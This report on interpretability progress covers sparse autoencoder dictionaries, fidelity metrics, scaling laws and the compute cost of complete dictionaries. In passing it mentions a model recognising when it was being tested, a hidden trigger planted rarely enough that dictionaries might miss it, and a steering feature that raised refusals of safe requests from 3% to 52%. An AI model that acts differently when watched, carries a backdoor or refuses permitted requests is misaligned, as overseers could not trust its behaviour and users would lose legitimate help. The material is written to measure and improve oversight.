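The lag for tracing one behaviour has fallen at every step in the table, from over five years for InceptionV1 to five months for Claude 3.5 Haiku, though there are only four cases and their methods differ. An analysis can also follow soon after a model's release and still concern a model well behind the frontier. Haiku was the smallest model in its series and scores 128, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a month before the Haiku study, scores 142. That difference is about a year of progress at the current rate of 14 points a year.

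Dictionaries for one layer appeared much sooner once the method was established. Llama 3.3 70B had one within a month of release, and R1 within about three. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, and Goodfire's download page lists a dictionary for layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b, last updated on 8 August. Its file name suggests that it came from a hackathon. The lag for single-layer dictionaries now depends mostly on whether anyone with enough computing power wants to make one, and it can hardly get shorter.

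There has been no such improvement in analyses that cover all of a model's layers. Llama Scope, a collection for Llama 3.1 8B, appeared about three months after the model in 2024, and Qwen-Scope appeared about three months after the first Qwen3.5 models in 2026. The collection by He and colleagues came out at least a year after the small Qwen3 models it covers. It includes every layer of the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions but only the first nine layers of the 8-billion version. He and colleagues describe such work on large models as still highly resource-intensive. A developer can cover all the layers of a commercial model, as the analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows, but that is the only closed model in the table analysed in such depth.

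An examination before release has no lag, so the useful figures are how many models get one and from which developers. All three examples in the table come from Anthropic. The Sonnet 4.5 system card devotes about 26 pages to the model's internals, including signs that it recognised when it was being tested. The Mythos Preview system card adds large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement learning transcripts. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses had contributed to its alignment assessment. Within a year, Anthropic had made the practice a recurring part of its releases. Sonnet 4.5 was also close to the frontier, scoring 147 on the ECI, three points below GPT-5, which had come out the month before.

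The lag between a model's release and its analysis depends on the method. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a technique for turning Claude's activations into text. Every model released earlier was either analysed with that technique months or years after its release or has yet to be. A short lag for sparse autoencoders therefore partly reflects how familiar the tool has become.

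### Who can examine which models

A researcher has to run a model with access to its weights to record or change its activations. Developers have that access to their own models, often before anyone else can use them. Most outsiders depend on open-weight models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on the ECI. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 152, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.

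Open-weight models may trail the frontier by more than four months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The time needed for analysis adds to this delay. If an open-weight model is four months behind at release, and outsiders need three more months to train a dictionary, they are studying capabilities that the frontier reached seven months earlier.

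Having the weights is not always enough to study a model. R1 is too large for most independent researchers to run, so Goodfire published databases of the texts that most strongly activate each feature. Anyone can use these to guess what a feature stands for, but testing the guess still requires running the model. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features from its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary because they were harmful or never activated, and invited safety researchers to request the full version. The company first offered the interpreted Llama model through an online service. By February 2026, when Goodfire said it had deprecated that service, it had released the dictionary for anyone to download.

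Public evidence can understate progress because developers do not have to publish what they find. Internal work may be months ahead of the papers, and researchers may publish a study long after they first analysed the model, so some of the lags in the table may be too long. Published work can also leave out a good deal. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and the units on some of their plots, for safety and competitive reasons.

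The same secrecy can make progress look greater than it is. A developer chooses which models, features and tests to describe, and outsiders cannot check whether the tools failed on the rest. For GPT-4, OpenAI released a viewer for the features but not the model they came from, so other researchers could read examples but could not change an activation to see what happened. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the steering experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and look for cases where a feature's label is wrong.

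## Measuring how well a dictionary reconstructs a model

A dictionary for one layer of a new open-weight model can now appear within days of the model's release, but it is a poor guide to the model if its features don't add up to something close to what the model computes. Some fidelity measures test this by comparing the dictionary's reconstruction with the original activations, and others by running the model on the reconstruction to see how much worse its predictions become. Even with a reconstruction that scores 98%, the model can be far weaker than the original.

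### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the list of numbers at one place in the model for one token. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary, and the decoder uses those activations to rebuild x:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f is the list of feature activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, so the decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's activation and adds up the results. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and in some variants small positive ones too, which leaves most features inactive on any one token.

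Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following quantity as small as possible:

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × penalty

The first term, the squared error, is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in x and x̂. The penalty grows as features become more active, and λ sets its weight. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without a penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce its input without separating out any meaningful features. If the penalty is too large, the autoencoder loses information.

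For example, suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly using the first two features with activations of 3 and 4, or the third alone with an activation of 5. The two options differ only in their penalty. The earliest designs used an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, which is 7 for the pair and 5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

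An L1 penalty also makes active features too weak. If λ is 1, the single feature at its correct strength of 5 gives a training loss of 5. At a strength of 4.5 the squared error rises to 0.25, but the penalty falls to 4.5, for a total of 4.75. Training therefore settles on a reconstruction that is 10% too small. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later variants avoid it:

- L1 autoencoders penalise the sum of the activations, which produces sparse features but shrinks them.
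- TopK autoencoders keep the *k* most active features for each token and set the rest to zero, so they need no penalty.
- JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature and set anything below it to zero. They penalise the number of active features, whatever their strength, and that number can vary from token to token.
- Matryoshka autoencoders have to rebuild x several times, first with a small part of the dictionary and then with larger and larger parts.

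The Matryoshka design addresses two problems that reconstruction error does not reveal. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary splits into several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. In feature absorption, a broad feature fails to activate on some inputs that fit its label because a narrower feature activates instead. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further by assigning features to parents and allowing a child feature to be active only when its parent is. Its dictionaries matched Matryoshka ones on most tests and contained more parent and child pairs that made sense together.

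### Three measures of fidelity

L0 is the average number of features active on a token, a measure of sparsity. An accuracy figure means little without it, because reconstruction gets easier as more features become active. Dictionary size matters too, because a larger dictionary also makes reconstruction easier. An infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly and still explain nothing, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, it could have a separate feature for each activation and an L0 of 1.

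The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the dictionary's error with the error from always guessing the average activation, x̄:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Variance explained is 1 − FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained. For example, suppose an activation is a single number, with the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four tokens. The average is 4, and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. If the dictionary's reconstructions are 2, 3, 4 and 7, its squared errors add up to 2. FVU is then 2 ÷ 20, or 10%, and variance explained is 90%.

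Variance explained gives every part of an activation equal weight, although the model may rely heavily on some parts and hardly use others. Researchers therefore also replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure its prediction loss. This loss is the average of −ln(p), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The increase over the original model's loss is the delta loss.

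Loss recovered turns this increase into a percentage by comparing it with the damage from removing the activation altogether:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_reconstructed) ÷ (L_removed − L_original)

The three terms are the model's prediction losses with the activation removed, with the activation replaced by its reconstruction, and with the activation left unchanged. To remove the activation, zero ablation replaces it with zeros and mean ablation replaces it with its average. The choice matters a great deal, especially in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its update. Replacing that list with zeros erases everything the earlier layers computed, so almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison.

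Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 with a reconstruction in place. The increase of 0.2 means the model typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability. The table shows the score for this increase under three invented baselines. The last row is for a different dictionary, which rebuilds the output of a single MLP and also raises the loss to 2.2.

| Baseline | Loss after removal | Loss recovered |
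|---|---|---|
| Residual stream set to zero | 12.0 | 98% |
| Residual stream set to its average | 7.0 | 96% |
| One MLP's output set to zero | 2.3 | 33% |

If zero ablation raised the loss to 22, the first score would be 99%. A much worse dictionary, one that raised the loss from 2.0 to 3.0, would still recover 90% in the first row, although the model would typically give the correct token only about a third of its former probability. In practice, the GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation but left GPT-4 predicting text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

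### The one-layer model of 2023

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer with a 512-neuron MLP. They called such a model "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Training dictionaries on a model this small took little compute, and having only one layer made each feature's effect on the output easy to calculate.

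Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. They illustrate why with a model that has one on/off neuron to distinguish four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, so they left the model as it was and trained a separate dictionary on it.

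They trained the dictionaries on 8 billion samples of the MLP's activations, with an L1 penalty. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team focused on one with 4,096. Some features stopped firing during training, so the team periodically reset them to represent activations that the dictionary reconstructed poorly.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) looked for a single number that would show whether a dictionary was good, but did not find a satisfactory one. One candidate, the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the activations, sometimes gave better scores to dictionaries with hundreds of active features per token than to much sparser ones. The paper instead combined reconstruction error with manual inspection of the features, measurements of how often each one fired, and experiments on toy models whose true features were known.

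"Towards Monosemanticity" examines in detail one feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in the same way, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The dictionary for a second copy of the transformer, trained from a different random start, contained a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the original Arabic feature.

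This is strong evidence that the Arabic feature is real and that the model uses it. But Bricken and colleagues picked features that were easy to test, and a writing system is unusually easy because its characters are a known set. The feature also doesn't fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", where another Arabic feature fires instead. This doesn't affect fidelity measures, because the two features together reconstruct the activation, but someone using only the first feature to detect Arabic would miss those cases.

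### Dictionaries for whole families of models

Later dictionaries covered much larger models. Where training aimed at particular L0 values, the last column gives them.

| Published | Model | Layers | Features per dictionary | Variant and L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | One-layer transformer | Its only MLP | 512 to 131,072 | L1 |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | Middle layer | Up to 34 million | L1 |
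| June 2024 | GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | Five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | TopK |
| August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | All | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| August 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | Three | 131,000 | JumpReLU |
| December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All | 16,000 to 1 million | JumpReLU, 10 to 150 |
| May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All | 32,000 to 128,000 | TopK, 50 or 100 |
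| June 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | All | 16,000 or 65,000 | JumpReLU, 80 or 160 |

Since 2024, the dictionaries in the table have covered more layers and models but have not grown larger. The table has no column for fidelity because the studies do not report it in the same way. The GPT-4 study reports loss recovered relative to zero ablation, while the Gemma studies and the June 2026 study plot curves of variance and delta loss.

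In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 dictionaries on the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. They covered three sites in every layer of the two smaller models: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The work used more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. The dictionaries contain over 30 million features, although many of these probably overlap.

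Variance unexplained was roughly the same at all three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher in the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because later layers receive everything through the residual stream. One MLP adds only a small part of that stream, so even a large error in the MLP's output changes the total only slightly.

In the 9B model's residual stream, larger dictionaries had better fidelity at the same sparsity. But Lieberum and colleagues warn that the extra features in a larger dictionary may represent common combinations of existing features instead of new concepts. In that case, better reconstruction would not mean that researchers had found more of what the model represents.

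Google DeepMind (2025) announced the second collection on 19 December 2025. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Training for the first collection controlled sparsity indirectly, through the size of the penalty. Training for the second penalised dictionaries for missing a chosen L0, which makes it easier to compare models at the same sparsity. The team also used a version of the Matryoshka method and added a penalty that eliminated features firing on more than 10% of tokens. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries with about 262,000 features and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people looking for features linked to a model's behaviour.

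Gemma Scope 2 also includes tools that span several layers. A crosscoder uses one set of features to rebuild the activations of four layers. A cross-layer transcoder learns to predict the outputs of all the MLPs from their inputs. Its parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues trained it only for the two smallest models. They also trained a few ordinary dictionaries further to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. The team notes in both the 2024 and 2025 papers that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

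Two collections for Qwen models followed in 2026. *Qwen-Scope*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. The second, by He and colleagues, covers the versions of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions, and adds the attention and MLP outputs for the two smaller models. It uses a public text dataset, FineWeb-Edu, which makes the training easier to reproduce.

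He and colleagues found that doubling L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed variance explained but generally brought the model's predictions closer to the original. Results also differed greatly between layers. In Qwen3-1.7B, dictionaries for the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in the next few, and then gradually improved. Results from a dictionary trained on one well-chosen layer can therefore be misleading about the whole model.

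In Qwen3-1.7B, dictionaries for the residual stream preserved performance better than those for attention outputs, the reverse of the delta loss results for Gemma 2. He and colleagues suggest that attention outputs depend more on relationships between tokens, so errors in them may do more damage. But the two studies recorded attention at different points, one before and one after a final multiplication by a table of weights. He and colleagues also describe their measure, which they call delta loss, as the extent to which the model's original performance can be recovered. If this means the share of lost performance that the dictionary restores, the measure will look worse at sites where removing the activation does little harm, like the single MLP in the worked example.

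For attention outputs, the dictionary with 65,000 features preserved performance less consistently than the one with 16,000. He et al. attribute this to feature splitting and absorption. Another possible cause is that the larger dictionary was trained too little, because both sizes were trained on 5 billion tokens, while Lieberum et al. increased training from 4 billion to 16 billion tokens as their dictionaries grew.

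They also tried strengthening a single feature to make the models refuse requests. On one test, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate rose from 69% to 95% for unsafe requests, but also from 3% to 52% for safe ones. The feature clearly affects refusal, but it does not separate harmful requests from harmless ones well enough to act as a safeguard.

### Whether larger models are harder to reconstruct

The best test changes only the size of the model, within one family, and holds L0 and dictionary size constant. Gao and colleagues came closest to this with a comparison within the GPT-4 family, in which larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Adding features to the dictionary also reduced error more slowly in larger models.

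There is less evidence from open-weight models. He and colleagues trained dictionaries with 16,000 features and a target L0 of 80 on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The dictionaries explained a high share of the variance in both models' residual streams and attention outputs, but a notably lower share in the MLP outputs of the larger model's middle layers. That fits the GPT-4 result at one of the three sites, but the comparison covers only two models, and the larger is little more than twice the size of the smaller.

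Gemma Scope 2 would allow a much better test. All five models have dictionaries with the same numbers of features and the same L0 targets, and the largest model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. However, McDougall and colleagues' plot of fidelity against sparsity covers only the 1-billion-parameter model. The dictionaries are public, so anyone with enough computing power could extend the plot to the other four.

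Qwen-Scope also includes dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, each with about 32,000 features and an L0 of 50. Both models represent each token with 2,048 numbers, but the second has almost 18 times as many parameters, though it uses only about 3 billion of them per token. Because the activations are the same length, comparing the two would show whether the same number of features captures less of a model that stores more knowledge.

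For its ordinary (non-mixture) models, the Qwen team gave every dictionary 16 times as many features as there are numbers in the activation. From Qwen3.5-2B to Qwen3.5-27B, the number of parameters rises 13.5-fold but the number of features rises only 2.5-fold. If the GPT-4 result holds for Qwen, that increase may be too small to keep fidelity constant. Even if fidelity did stay constant, that would not show how it changes with model size when the number of features is fixed.

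The ranking of tools may also differ between models. Lieberum and colleagues trained single-layer transcoders on Gemma 2 2B, and these raised the loss more than dictionaries for MLP outputs did. Other researchers had found the opposite in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues say possible reasons include poor scaling to larger or more modern models, differences in training, and errors in the code.

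Fidelity seems to fall as models grow if the dictionary stays the same size, but most of the evidence comes from one company's unreleased models. Better training methods improve fidelity. Gao and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries reconstruct better than L1 dictionaries with the same number of features and the same sparsity, and that the advantage increases with dictionary size. Finding out which effect has been stronger since 2023 would require running the same test on old and new dictionaries.

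### When two published figures are comparable

Two fidelity scores can be compared directly only if the L0, dictionary size, layer and site all match. Reconstructing MLP outputs in layer 3 is a different problem from reconstructing the residual stream in layer 20, even in the same model.

The length of the test passages also affects the score. In Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error was close to zero on the first few tokens of a passage, then rose quickly. It levelled off after about 100 tokens for attention outputs and more gradually for the residual stream. Gao and colleagues used 64-token passages, while the Gemma and Qwen3 studies used 1,024-token passages. Early tokens are easier to reconstruct and make up a larger share of short passages, so Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 figures may look somewhat better by comparison.

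How well a dictionary reconstructs a model also depends on the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues tested dictionaries on several collections and found that they did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on multilingual European Parliament proceedings. They suspect the poor result arose because the training text was mostly English. A dictionary that scores well on English web pages could therefore miss much of what a model does in another language.

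A few extreme activations can distort variance explained. The first token of a passage often has a far larger activation than the rest, and the Qwen team filtered out such outliers during training. Suppose 999 tokens each have a squared distance of 1 from the average activation, and one outlier has a squared distance of 9,001. A dictionary that rebuilds the outlier perfectly and returns the average for every other token leaves an error of 999 out of 10,000. It explains 90% of the variance but gives no information about the other 999 tokens. The Gemma studies exclude the special token that marks the start of a passage, so their scores are not comparable with scores that include it.

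Loss recovered scores are comparable only if they use the same baseline and the same version of the model. Lieberum and colleagues took dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on the chat version. On the chat model's replies, these dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat model did, although the gap in variance explained was wider. On users' messages, replacing the chat model's activations with the base dictionaries' reconstructions sometimes lowered the loss. Chat training does not teach a model to predict what users write, so the chat model can predict their messages better from activations that resemble the base model's. When the loss falls, loss recovered would exceed 100%, even though the reconstructions differ from the activations they are supposed to copy.

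## Estimating what dictionaries leave out and what a complete one would cost

When reconstructions from OpenAI's dictionary replaced GPT-4's activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. This figure is more useful than loss recovered for judging whether interpretability is catching up, because it measures what the dictionary leaves out in training compute, which is also used to measure the growth of models.

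### Converting reconstruction error into training compute

Gao and colleagues measured GPT-4's prediction loss after replacing its activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, then compared it with the losses of ordinary language models. Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, so a developer can use a curve fitted to past models to estimate how much compute would produce a given loss.

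Suppose a developer finds that loss equals 1.5 + (C ÷ C₀)^−0.05, where C is a model's training compute and C₀ is the compute of the model under study. That model has a loss of 2.5. A dictionary that raises the loss to 2.62 gives it the same loss as a model trained with about 10% of C₀. A better dictionary, which raises the loss only to 2.56, matches a model trained with 31%. If setting the activations to zero gives a loss of 12, the two dictionaries differ by less than one percentage point in loss recovered, even though the better one matches a model trained with three times as much compute.

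Epoch AI estimates that a tenth of GPT-4's training compute is about seven times GPT-3's, and that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, the tenfold loss in effective compute from using the dictionary equals about 17 months of growth.

This does not mean researchers understand 10% of GPT-4, because two models with the same average loss can have different abilities, and the test replaced activations at only one layer. It also used the features' exact activations, whether or not anyone could explain them. In a stricter test on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues predicted each feature's activation from a simple description of the text patterns that trigger it. The result explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens do, which is a weak baseline. They also wrote that many activations of their GPT-4 features did not yet fit a single meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders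 for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting reconstruction, sparsity, meaning and prediction loss separately, and the GPT-4 case supports that advice.

The measure also gets stricter as models improve. In the invented example, a model with 100 times as much compute starts with a lower loss, and the same increase of 0.12 would raise its loss to that of a model trained on only 6% of its compute. Dictionaries would have to become more accurate to keep the percentage constant.

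### How error falls as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here *n* is the number of features, *k* is the number active on each token, and L is the fraction of variance unexplained. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on *n*, so L cannot fall below it. With 50 active features, the first term is proportional to n^−0.181 and the second is 19%. The table shows the formula's results for four dictionary sizes.

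| Features | Error that more features can remove | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 20% | 19% | 39% |
| 1 million | 14% | 19% | 33% |
| 16 million | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| 1 billion | 4% | 19% | 23% |

The formula describes dictionaries trained until they stop improving. OpenAI lacked the compute to train the 16-million-feature dictionary that far, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

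Halving the removable error takes about 46 times as many features. Allowing more active features per token (*k*) helps somewhat. At *k* = 128, the exponent improves to 0.22 and the error floor drops to 18%. But each token then takes more work to interpret, and the formula holds only while *k* is small.

Larger dictionaries also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed rose roughly as *n*^0.65. Compute per token is proportional to *n*, so total compute rises as *n*^1.65, and halving the removable error takes about 550 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because there would eventually be almost no training examples for each feature.

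The need for data may already grow faster than that. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, varying the number of distinct activations while keeping the total amount of training fixed. A dictionary with 16,000 features stopped benefiting from more distinct activations at 20 to 40 million. One with 128,000 features needed 160 to 320 million, so the requirement grew in proportion to size. Beyond that point, repeating stored activations worked nearly as well as collecting new ones. This cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in many of their runs, but it does not reduce the compute needed to train the dictionary. They also estimate that with 32 active features, even an unlimited dictionary would explain 76% of the variance, compared with 72% in their best run.

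Keeping fidelity constant is harder in larger models. Gao and colleagues give no formula for how much the exponent worsened in the larger models of the GPT-4 family, but even a small change greatly increases the number of features needed. If removable error equals n^−0.20, reducing it to 10% takes 100,000 features. If it equals n^−0.16, the same reduction takes 1.8 million. No dictionary of any size can bring total error below the floor.

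Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries with 32,000 features, 32 of them active on each token, near the middle of three open-weight Qwen3 models. The dictionaries explained 79.6% of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The comparison covers only one layer per model, but it is consistent with the GPT-4 result.

### What the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contained and lacked

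Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active per token on average. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
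| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. The "over 30 million features" that Amodei cited therefore overstates what Anthropic found in the model. OpenAI largely solved the problem of dead features a few weeks later. It initialized each feature's encoder and decoder in the same direction and added a training term that pushed dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7% of the features in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead, which left about 15 million live ones.

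Some of the features in Sonnet were general. One activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. When the researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another activated on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on typing errors in English prose. Raising it made the model invent an error message for correct code. Strongly suppressing it when the code had a bug made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most features did not simply duplicate a single neuron.

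The researchers also looked for concepts that the dictionaries lacked. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often the word appeared in training text. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

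A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept may still represent it through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues note that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Some features also split in larger dictionaries. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became eleven narrower ones in the largest, though the larger dictionaries contained earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

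The team thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They wrote that finding them in every layer with current methods would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They called this untenable and suggested designing dictionaries that use only some of their parameters on each token, or that learn rare features from less data.

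### What the remaining error consists of

If the error consisted only of features the dictionary had not yet learned, a larger dictionary would eventually remove it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They used linear regression to predict each dictionary's error from the original activation, and this explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. They call the predicted part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

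Linear error shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across a wide range of dictionary sizes at the same sparsity, although it fell somewhat in other layers. To see whether nonlinear error contained undiscovered features, the researchers trained a new dictionary on each type of error. The dictionary trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are modest, but they suggest that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features than linear error. Both types still damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

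A better method for choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Larger dictionaries mostly did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so it was predictable where the errors would occur.

One possible explanation is that some concepts do not correspond to single directions. The days of the week, for example, might lie on a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, showed that dividing a circle into short arcs among dozens of features can keep reducing a dictionary's training loss. If the circle is common enough, another arc may reduce the loss more than a feature for a rare concept would. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct concepts. But when points also varied in distance from the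 centre, the benefit of extra features levelled off early. The researchers could not determine which case real models resemble, so counts of live features may greatly overstate the number of concepts found.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for signs of such shapes in 844 public dictionaries covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The benefit of adding features varied greatly between layers, and the curvature of the activations predicted this variation better than layer depth. They then trained dictionaries on 150 artificial shapes. A shape's number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly error fell as dictionaries grew, while its curvature mainly determined how much error remained in the largest dictionary. Dictionaries reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly.

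This fits the idea of a floor, since a few straight directions can only approximate a curved surface. The evidence from real models is weaker, because Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers and the public dictionaries had received different amounts of training. Nobody has shown that the floor would remain in an infinitely large dictionary.

### A rough cost estimate

A dictionary with *n* features for activations of length *d* has about 2nd weights. Training normally takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, or 12nd in total. Skipping the inactive features can reduce this by up to a factor of six, according to Gao and colleagues, who trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens. The estimates below rest on these further assumptions:

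- GPT-4 represents each token with 12,288 numbers, as GPT-3 does, and has 100 layers. OpenAI has disclosed neither figure.
- GPT-4's training compute matches Epoch AI's estimate. The other models took 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, 8 trillion for Gemma 2 9B and 2 trillion for Gemma 2 2B.
- Trial runs and the cost of running the model to collect activations are excluded for GPT-4 and Llama.

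| Dictionaries | Dictionary compute (FLOP) | Model compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one layer, 128,000 features | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10²³ | 0.001% |
| GPT-4, one layer, 16 million features | 1.6 × 10²² to 9 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.08% to 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 collection, over 2,000 dictionaries | more than 6 × 10²² | 5 × 10²³ | about 13% |

The Gemma figure compares a fifth of GPT-3's compute, the minimum Google DeepMind reported, with the compute for the 2B and 9B models. It is somewhat too high for those two models because the collection also includes a few dictionaries for the 27B model.

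Published dictionaries have therefore taken little compute compared with training the models they describe, but a complete one would take a lot. If a complete dictionary has a billion features per layer, it would by the frequency rule cover concepts that appear about once in a billion tokens. Each layer's dictionary would be 62.5 times the size of the GPT-4 dictionary. If the training data grows as n^0.65, one layer would take about 0.7 times GPT-4's entire training compute, and 100 layers would take about 70 times. If the data has to grow in proportion to *n*, as the Llama results suggest, one layer would take 3 times GPT-4's training compute, and 100 layers would take about 300 times. These estimates already include the full sixfold saving.

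This supports the Anthropic team's statement about the compute required, although the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so it takes about three years to grow 70- to 300-fold. A company willing to use as much compute on a dictionary as on its largest model could therefore build a complete one only for models about three years old, or older if larger models need disproportionately more features. A billion features would still leave 23% of the variance in GPT-4's activations unexplained, if the formula holds that far.

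Methods that need less compute could change this. Sharing features between layers would avoid learning the same concept many times, and the compute needed for a complete dictionary would not matter if Cammarata is right that neurons can be interpreted without one.

### Whether the important features come first

A complete dictionary may be unnecessary if the features that matter most are among the first to appear. For example, someone checking a model for deception does not need a feature for every London borough.

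There is good evidence that dictionaries learn common features first. Sonnet's dictionaries followed this pattern, and Michaud and colleagues derive it for concepts that are either present or absent, because capturing a feature that is active more often removes more error. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) shows mathematically that, under its assumptions, larger dictionaries recover more of a model's basic features, starting with the most prevalent. It also predicts that features found in a small dictionary will persist in every larger one, which researchers can check.

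But a feature can be rare and still important. Training text may mention a particular nerve agent very rarely, and someone who plants a hidden trigger would probably choose a rare one. Sonnet's largest dictionary did contain a feature for making biological weapons, so some dangerous subjects are common enough to find, but one example is weak evidence about the others.

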